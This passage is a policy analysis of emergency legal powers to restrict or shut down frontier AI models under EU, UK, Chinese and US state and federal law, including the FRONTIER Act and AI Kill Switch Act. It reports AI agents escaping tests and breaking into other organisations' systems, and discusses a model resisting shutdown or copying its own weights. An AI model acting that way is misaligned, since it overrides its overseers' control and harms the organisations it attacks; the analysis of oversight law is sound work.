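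Although Article 93 calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €600 million. A developer that expected to lose more than that by withdrawing its best model might prefer to pay. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make continued refusal more expensive, but it does not clearly give the Commission the power to impose them.

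### Interim measures

The act's articles on general-purpose models contain no separate emergency procedure. The Commission created one in its July regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Its Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The Commission must also find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the developer appears, on initial review, to have broken the act.

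This is a full emergency order. The regulation requires no prior hearing and sets no expiry date for the measures. The regulation has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the Commission had its other enforcement powers for eight days before it gained this one.

The Commission can order an interim measure only if it finds an infringement, so it could not use this power against a model that became dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, although it does list refusing a request under Article 93. The Commission would probably have to fine the developer for the underlying infringement instead.

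The third weakness is the legal basis. The AI Act allows the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that ordering a model off the market is a new power, which only the EU's legislators can create. The Commission could reply that the act already lets it request a withdrawal and that the regulation only specifies when it may do so. No court has ruled on this.

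### The fastest lawful sequence

The table shows how quickly the Commission could act if a case began on Monday 16 November 2026 and the developer ignored the order.

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16 November | The AI Office learns of the danger and requests information under Article 91 | The Commission sets the deadline, here one day |
| Tuesday 17 November | The developer replies | The deadline runs from the next working day |
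| Wednesday 18 November | The Commission orders interim measures and makes an urgent request for withdrawal under Article 93 | No minimum |
| Thursday 19 November | The Commission sends preliminary findings under Article 101 | No minimum |
| Thursday 10 December | The developer's time to answer the findings runs out | At least 21 days |
| Friday 11 December | The Commission can impose a fine | No minimum |

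The Commission could restrict a model in about three days, or in one day if it already had the evidence. The first fine would take almost four weeks.

The withdrawal would also take longer if it were not urgent. Article 94 of the AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety rules, which normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority restricts a product. If the Commission gave notice on 18 November, it could not make the request before 3 December. The rules waive this period when the measure is too urgent to wait, but the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Starting from a panel alert on 16 November could add two weeks, because the AI Office would have until 30 November to process it.

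These are legal minimums, and the Commission rarely works at that speed. It has had a similar power in competition law since 2004 and first used it in October 2019, against the American chipmaker Broadcom. The order came almost four months after the Commission set out its objections. Officials would have a stronger reason to hurry in an AI emergency, but no experience of doing so.

A developer could challenge the order in the EU courts, but the order would stay in force unless the developer also persuaded a judge to suspend it.

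### Models in testing and inside companies

The act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the EU market. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the act) quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. It also excludes a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

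A company that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own AI research would probably fall outside the act. The Commission might still know about the model, because its guidance says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But the strongest measures in Article 93 all concern the market, and a developer cannot withdraw a model it has never released. None of these measures would clearly stop a training run either.

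In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic later reported three cases in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Specialists think the act does not apply to such incidents because it excludes testing before release, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the companies had meant to keep these tests in isolated environments.

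According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but it would not let it stop a test beforehand, even if it had good reason to expect an escape.

### What the Commission has done so far

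The AI Office still prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues. The Commission's guidance calls them "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler saw the process first-hand. One set of requests covered safety, security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

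On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

By mid-October the press was describing the Commission's inquiries as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic and the first test of the act's enforcement (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested the act's reach. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later described a more modest process, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had answered general questions about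 outside testing and monitoring, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions specifically about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe.

Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission sent those questions almost four months after the Hugging Face attack began and three months after its enforcement powers took effect. She said information requests are always the first step and a formal investigation may follow. In October the Commission had not found an infringement or imposed a penalty. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting questions to the two companies rather than measures against them.

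The Commission has a power it could lawfully use within days, but so far it has used only its mildest powers. Its caution may be reasonable, since the known attacks were over by the time it could enforce the act. But that caution also means nobody has seen how the Commission would handle a model that was still causing harm.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI probably knows more about frontier models than most regulators, but it cannot give a developer orders, because no statute lets it demand a model, inspect a company or delay a release. Developers voluntarily let it test their models. If one refused, the institute could advise ministers or publish its concerns.

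Other British regulators have powers over particular uses of AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act. But the act deals with illegal content and harm to children, so it would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that could attack computer networks or help someone make a weapon.

The broadest fallback is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make temporary laws in an emergency. Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or one of its parts or regions. War or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security also counts. Damage to human welfare has a closed list of forms, including:

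- loss of life, illness or injury
- damage to property
- disruption of the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of communications, transport or health services.

The definition does not mention AI, but an attack on the electricity grid by a model would easily fit it. The cause may also lie outside the country. A model that has not yet done anything is a harder case, because section 21 requires that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is "about to occur", and that the need for new rules is urgent. Existing law must also be too slow or possibly too weak to deal with the emergency. A warning that a model could one day help somebody make a biological weapon would probably not meet this test, but evidence that a particular group was using it to make one might.

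The King normally makes emergency regulations through an Order in Council, on the advice of ministers. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, a senior Secretary of State or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations directly. No hearing or waiting period is required, so a minister could act the same day.

The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including prohibiting specified activities and requisitioning property, but they must be proportionate and cannot amend the Human Rights Act. They could therefore stop a training run or internal use at a company such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The EU's market-based powers do not clearly cover either activity. If a model were in an American data centre, the government could only restrict what happens in Britain, for example by ordering internet providers to block access.

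These powers expire quickly. A senior minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they last at most 30 days, although the government can make new ones if the conditions still hold. Breaking them can carry at most three months in prison, which may do little to deter a large company.

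The Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers a standing power, but it is very general, so a minister would have to draft the AI rules during the crisis and then defend them in court as necessary and proportionate. Ministers chose not to use Part 2 of the Act even in the coronavirus pandemic. They relied instead on public health law and on a new act that Parliament passed in six days in March 2020, which is twice as long as the hypothetical EU sequence takes to reach an order.

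### China

China's authorities can suspend an AI service under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have applied since August 2023. The main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and has close ties to the Communist Party's leadership. Officials can also inspect a service and require its provider to explain the training data and algorithms.

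Under Article 21 of the measures, the authorities penalize most violations using existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. For a foreign service that breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can tell other bodies to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking it.

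The measures set no minimum time before a suspension, but China's general law on administrative penalties gives a company the right to request a hearing before an authority orders it to stop doing business. If a court treated the suspension of one AI service as such an order, this right might delay a formal penalty by a week or more. Officials can also act less formally, such as by summoning a company's managers and telling them what to change.

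The Cyberspace Administration of China can restrict a service within days, before finishing a review, as it did with the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021. On Friday 2 July, two days after Didi sold shares in New York, the agency announced a cybersecurity review and stopped the app from registering new users during the review. On Sunday it ordered app stores to remove the app. Existing users could keep using it, and the case concerned data rather than AI.

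China's 2023 generative AI measures have a gap similar to the EU's. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Officials would have to use other laws to stop a training run or internal use.

China might be able to act under its Emergency Response Law, which it revised in 2024. The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents, where "social security" means something closer to public order than to welfare payments. During an accident, the government in charge can halt business activities that might make the harm worse. That wording could cover a data centre running a dangerous model, but the law does not list AI as a separate kind of emergency. It mentions AI as a technology that can help the authorities respond.

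China's national emergency plan, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks to prepare for. Such a plan assigns responsibilities to officials but does not by itself create a new power over companies. The Cybersecurity Law provides a blunter power. It lets the authorities, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to protect national security or deal with a major public-order incident.

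Under Chinese law, officials must find a rule violation to suspend a public service and must stretch general emergency law to stop anything else. But a company would have little chance of resisting them in court, so these legal limits probably matter less than in Europe. Outsiders can learn little about how the authorities would judge a model's danger or whether they have rehearsed an intervention.

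### California, New York and Illinois

The only US laws specifically about catastrophic risks from frontier models are state laws. They mainly require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing those risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York required developers to be able to shut a model down. That requirement came from an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

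California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a developer breaks these duties or does not follow its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services cannot order the developer to change anything.

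New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so at the end of 2026 nobody can enforce its safety duties. The attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department closed Signature Bank, but the act gives it no comparable power to close an AI developer or suspend a model.

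Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to have an outside party audit them, while California and New York make such audits optional. CSIS reports that the New York bill originally required audits but lost that provision after fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added a similar duty in July 2025 and then removed it. An auditor who discovers that a developer has ignored its own safety plan cannot make it stop, and a scheduled audit may come months after the problem began.

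To obtain a penalty, the attorney general has to investigate, file a case and persuade a court, and unlike under a stop order, the model can stay online throughout. The prospect of a fine may make a developer more careful, but $1 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Bad publicity or lawsuits from victims would probably worry it more.

The states have one untested way to move faster. Attorneys general can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, sometimes within a day, under general laws against unlawful business practices. California's attorney general might argue that a developer breaking its own safety framework violates SB 53, and that this violation is unlawful under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The developer could answer that the legislature chose a limited fine as the penalty for this conduct. A judge with no technical staff would decide. If the developer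 had followed its framework, even a weak one, the attorney general would have no violation to cite.

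## Emergency orders in the bills before Congress

On 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a company to restrict or stop a frontier model. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), written by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, gives a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It also requires large AI companies to keep a working way to shut their systems down.

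Neither bill requires a foreign user or an export, so both would cover cases that the June letter to Anthropic could not.

### What the Commerce Secretary could stop

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of mass casualties or enormous property damage. This would cover training runs and models that a company uses only to speed up its own research. The power would apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if the developer has no revenue.

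An order may apply only to certain people, purposes or means of access, or only while the developer lacks a particular safeguard. For example, the Secretary could forbid a company to connect a model to the internet but let its engineers keep testing it offline. The June letter restricted access by nationality because export law works that way, and Anthropic had to cut off all users. Under section 8 the Secretary could instead restrict only the dangerous activity, provided the danger was grave enough.

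Under section 8, the Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can decide without that official's agreement. This would make decisions faster than in the 2023 bank rescue, but nobody else in the government would have the formal power to block them.

Every order must name the developer and the model, describe what makes the activity dangerous, set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the order. If the developer itself could remove the danger, the order must explain how. In June, members of Congress had to write to Lutnick to ask what Anthropic would have to do to get its controls lifted.

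The order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer. It also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows about the order and helps the developer carry on, which would probably include a cloud company that kept running the model. Unless the order excludes them, it also covers fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model, versions merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

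### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination, not a technical assessment. The Secretary must normally first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so a few hours might be enough. If the risk is too imminent, the Secretary can skip this step, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. Sacks and Anthropic still disagree about whether the company refused to fix Fable 5 before the June letter. Section 8 would make the discussion of a fix a legal step, and there would probably be a record of it.

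A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has already published methods for judging such risks, the department must apply them and attach the results. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a new finding on current facts each time.

Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must offer the developer an expedited hearing. The developer has ten days after being served to apply for one. The Secretary has 30 days after receiving the application to hold the hearing and decide.

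Suppose the department serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer applies on day 10. The decision is due by day 40 and the provisional order lapses on day 45, which leaves five days to issue a final order. The Secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is in force. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the restrictions would end, and the Secretary could not impose similar ones through another provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. The developer could then switch the model back on even if the original danger remained.

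The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions only the 45-day limit, but under the bill a provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer applies on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the order lapses by day 38.

| | Developer applies on day 1 | Developer applies on day 10 | Developer never applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing decision due | Day 31 | Day 40 | None |
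| Provisional order lapses | Day 38 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Time for a final order | 7 days after the decision | 5 days after the decision | Day 11 to day 45 |
| Latest expiry of the first final order | Day 128 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

If the Secretary takes the full 30 days, applying within the first week shortens the provisional order. From day 8, the 45-day limit ends the order first, so applying earlier only brings the decision forward. An early applicant is free of the order up to a week sooner if the department fails to act, but also gives the department two more days after the decision to prepare a final order.

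The seven-day rule gives the Secretary a reason to decide slowly. Rejecting the developer's case on day 15 would mean issuing a final order by day 22. If the evidence were still thin, the Secretary might take all the time available to decide, and the model would stay offline until then.

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the department would in effect review its own order. Separately, the developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the restrictions, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The Secretary must lift them once the order's criteria are met or the risk has passed.

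### Courts and penalties under section 8

A developer must wait until a provisional order becomes final before taking its ordinary objections to court. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. Suing does not suspend the order. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. American courts applying this standard usually defer to an agency's technical judgment.

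If the provisional order lapses and no final order follows, the developer never gets this review. Commerce restricted Fable 5 for 18 days in June. Under section 8, a shutdown that long could begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence.

The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. The exception does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power in order to punish a company for its speech, which is the kind of claim Anthropic makes about the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. A court might hear such a claim anyway, because American judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, but the developer would first have to argue that the court has jurisdiction while its model stayed offline.

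Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. That may not worry the largest companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was $47 billion, or about $129 million a day, so one such fine would be less than a tenth of its daily revenue. Two other provisions would worry its managers more. Once the Attorney General shows a violation, a court must order compliance, without the usual proof that money could not repair the harm. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or gets someone else to break it, also risks up to ten years in prison.

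### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also be the only way a federal department or official, including the President, could restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. If officials tried to act another way, the developer could ask the district court in Washington to block them.

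The case for the clause is easy to see after June. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, commented on the longer draft from which the FRONTIER Act came and called the powers that officials now rely on potentially "legally questionable". It noted that they were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. With a clear statute, government lawyers would not have to spend the first day of an emergency searching through export and sanctions law, and developers would know who could give them orders and on what terms. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes him promising developers "clear rules of the road".

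The clause would probably speed up an intervention when the Commerce Secretary agrees that it is necessary. But if the National Security Agency believed that a model was about to cause a disaster and the Secretary was unconvinced, the clause would prevent another department from acting under an old statute, which it could at least try under current law. The President could press the Secretary to act or replace the Secretary with a temporary appointee, but that is a clumsy way to handle an imminent risk.

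How much the government would lose depends on the case. The alternatives are already weak for stopping an American training run, since neither the Defense Production Act nor the sanctions laws clearly allow it. They are stronger when the concern is foreign access, as it was in June.

What counts as the same ground is also open to dispute. The clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for acting, so BIS could still send a letter about foreign military-intelligence users, as it did in June. Had the clause been law then, Anthropic could have pointed to Sacks's talk of a "cyber weapon" and argued that the real concern was catastrophe. Officials might learn to understate the danger by calling it an espionage problem, which would let them send a private letter with no expiry date and avoid a hearing, a deadline and a report to Congress.

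The clause raises a similar difficulty for informal pressure, because it covers any action that has the "purpose or effect" of limiting or attaching conditions to a model's use. A developer that regretted agreeing to a request, such as the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, might argue that the request was unauthorised. Declaring the request unenforceable would change little, because it was never enforceable, but officials might hesitate to make such requests without asking a lawyer.

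### Homeland Security's orders

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's civilian cyber-defence agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but, as in the FRONTIER Act, would not need their consent.

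According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, the Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary must first determine that a listed incident, such as a loss of control, has already occurred. A warning of an imminent incident would not be enough, although it could be under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

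Once there has been an incident, the response must be proportionate to its nature and urgency. The bill describes a range of measures for companies to be able to take:

- slowing the model down, or giving it less computing power
- limiting users' access, or disabling one dangerous capability
- suspending particular accounts or patterns of use
- moving customers to a backup or an earlier version
- shutting the system down.

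The Secretary could issue an order without first holding a hearing. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance through an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains no comparable inspection power, so Commerce would have to rely on other sources to learn that a company had quietly kept using a model.

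A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so even a company that petitions in the last hour will have a decision by the end of day 7. Within 60 days of the order, the company can also challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, and does not bar the court from suspending the order.

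That is much earlier court review than the FRONTIER Act allows. However, a Homeland Security order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

A company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure for a single violation. Other breaches of the bill could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary must give the company notice and a hearing. The bill has no criminal penalties. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, which may be the more useful remedy while a model is still running.

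If Congress passed both bills as introduced, they would conflict. Under the exclusivity clause, another law counts only if it expressly refers to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. A developer could therefore argue that Homeland Security had no authority to shut down a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could answer that it was responding to a past incident, or that Congress had plainly meant both laws to work. Congress could settle the question by adding a reference to section 8 to the AI Kill Switch Act.

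### Testing the shutdown duty

An order to stop a model is useful only if the company can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act gives CISA 90 days after enactment to write a rule requiring covered companies to maintain that ability. Companies must be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers or actions), cut off users' access, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for doing this, so companies may have to comply before the standards are out.

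The duty covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies only to companies that operate such a system or a product that incorporates it, make it available to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems used only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes are exempt. CISA must review these definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could widen them.

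A hosted model is easy to shut down because its weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can withdraw such a model worldwide within hours. Withdrawal would also stop an agent that was attacking outside computers if its model still ran on the developer's servers, though any malicious program it had already planted elsewhere could keep working. It would not stop a copy of the weights that a thief, or the model itself, had moved to another machine.

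A model is harder to switch off when other organisations depend on it, as a hospital might if it ran its records system on the model. The bill directs CISA to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and moving customers to an earlier version would reduce that risk. But the company would have to keep the earlier version ready, and the bill only directs CISA to consider requiring this.

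The wording is less clear for an internal model. The definition of a covered company refers to a technology that it offers to third parties and earns money from. On a strict reading, a company has no duty for a model it has never released. But once a company qualifies through a public product, the duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which might include its unreleased models. OpenAI would then have to be able to stop both its public and its unreleased models. A well-funded start-up that used a powerful model only for its own research would have no duty under either reading, because it would have no customers and no revenue. Commerce could still restrict that model under the FRONTIER Act, but section 8 does not require the start-up to build a shutdown mechanism beforehand.

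The listed abilities also don't explicitly mention training runs. They all concern a system that is already producing answers or serving users. CISA might interpret "shut down such technology" to include stopping further training, whereas the FRONTIER Act explicitly mentions "development".

Published weights are the hardest case because the developer can close its own website and hosted service but cannot reach copies that people have downloaded. If CISA interpreted the duty as an ability to stop every copy, nobody could publish the weights of a covered model. If the duty applied only to the developer's own service, the developer could comply fully while the model kept running elsewhere.

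Many companies that publish model weights would probably fall outside the bill anyway. Offering a file to download may not count as a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", and a company that gives a model away may never earn $500 million from it. CISA must consider how developers make weights available when it revises the definitions, so the drafters evidently saw the issue but did not resolve it. A large cloud company that sold access to a published model could be covered, which would at least let the government stop the biggest hosts. Lieu's own case for urgency is about closed models. In an August interview posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

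The FRONTIER Act would work better before a developer publishes a model's weights. Its definition of deployment includes giving a model to others to copy or modify, so the Secretary could forbid the release. After publication, an order would bind the developer and those helping it, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights. The rule on modified versions would not change this, because it determines only which models an order covers.

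### Misuse, mistakes and models nobody can identify

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a government kill switch would help in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he said officials were "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against cyber intrusions.

The July attack partly supports him. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had caused it. During those five days, an official with either bill's powers would have known about the attack but not which company to order to stop. The attack was over by the time OpenAI made its announcement, but an order could still have prevented another by restricting the models until OpenAI had fixed its test environment.

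A model could also interfere with its own shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act counts such interference as an incident, but it does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown or prove that it works against a model that resists it. A company could satisfy the rule with software controls that the most capable model might learn to evade. Cutting power to the machines is a cruder fallback that would work only if the company knew where every copy was running.

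Thierer's stronger objection is that a mandated switch over an information system would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". *Reason* recalls that an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 failed partly because people feared it would threaten free speech. The AI Kill Switch Act gives some grounds for this worry. Companies would have to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or even the product's terms of service. After an incident, the Secretary could order such suspensions. The order would have to be proportionate, but the bill lets only the company appeal, not the suspended user.

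The FRONTIER Act's safeguards against abuse are more detailed. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of every order and the reasons for it within three days, and must publish final orders with sensitive details removed. Provisional orders do not have to be published, so the public might not learn of one unless the company or Congress disclosed it, and a Secretary who wanted to punish a critic could do a lot of damage in 45 days.

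An honest mistake could do just as much damage. At Anthropic's annualised revenue in May, 45 days of sales come to about $5.8 billion. An order against one model would cost less than that, but neither emergency power provides compensation. The best protection in both bills is that officials can restrict one capability or one group of users instead of the whole system, but someone would have to understand the model well enough to know which restriction would work.

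Thierer also predicts that companies would do only what the rule requires instead of competing to be safer, and that American developers would fall behind foreign ones that American law does not govern. The first concern applies more to the permanent shutdown duty than to emergency orders. Building an off switch for a hosted model also seems unlikely to be a serious handicap, since Anthropic already had one. The concern about foreign developers is more serious when officials use the power. A long suspension would give a Chinese competitor time to catch up, and customers might hesitate to depend on a model that the government could withdraw overnight.

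Several AI-safety groups disagree with him. The AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute issued statements supporting Lieu's bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, criticised the discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act but later backed the revised bill, according to a statement by Trahan carried by Capitol Releases.

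### Where the bills stood in December

Neither bill had become law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of its co-sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped instead for a hearing in November and thought that his package of AI bills might reach the House floor as one bill in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

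Then Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The July bill would displace state laws on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. Her version would displace only those that are less strict than the federal rules. It would also expand incident reporting and give developers new disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. None of the reported changes concerns emergency orders, so section 8 may survive unchanged.

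Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year, but PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* reported that it was still in committee in late August. On 18 November, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, placed both bills on the agenda of the next Congress and counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act. Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the Kill Switch Act, has since become a co-chairman of a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members, which should help keep attention on their bill.

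Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and could change the text. The bills will also compete with more drastic proposals, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

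Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's executive order in June ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. He might dislike the exclusivity clause because it would bar him from using other laws on the same ground, but the Commerce Secretary, who would gain the new power, works for him.

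## Emergency powers proposed in the states and abroad, and before 2026

California could create an emergency power over AI models before Congress does. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended letting state officials shut down a dangerous model immediately. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a weaker version of this power two years earlier. In Britain, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill would also give ministers an emergency power. Older federal proposals in the United States and Canada mostly relied on testing or licensing models in advance, and only two would clearly have let an official interrupt a running model.

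### California's shutdown power

Newsom commissioned the recommendations on 18 September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. He told two state agencies to work out, among other things, how the law could require a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency then wrote the 85-page report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November as "a template" for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

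The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), gives the power only to "the state", so a bill would have to name the official who can use it. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate because it already receives developers' incident reports under SB 53, though it is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes.

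Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Turkish news agency Anadolu. That sounds stricter than the FRONTIER Act, under which a preliminary determination would be enough for a first order.

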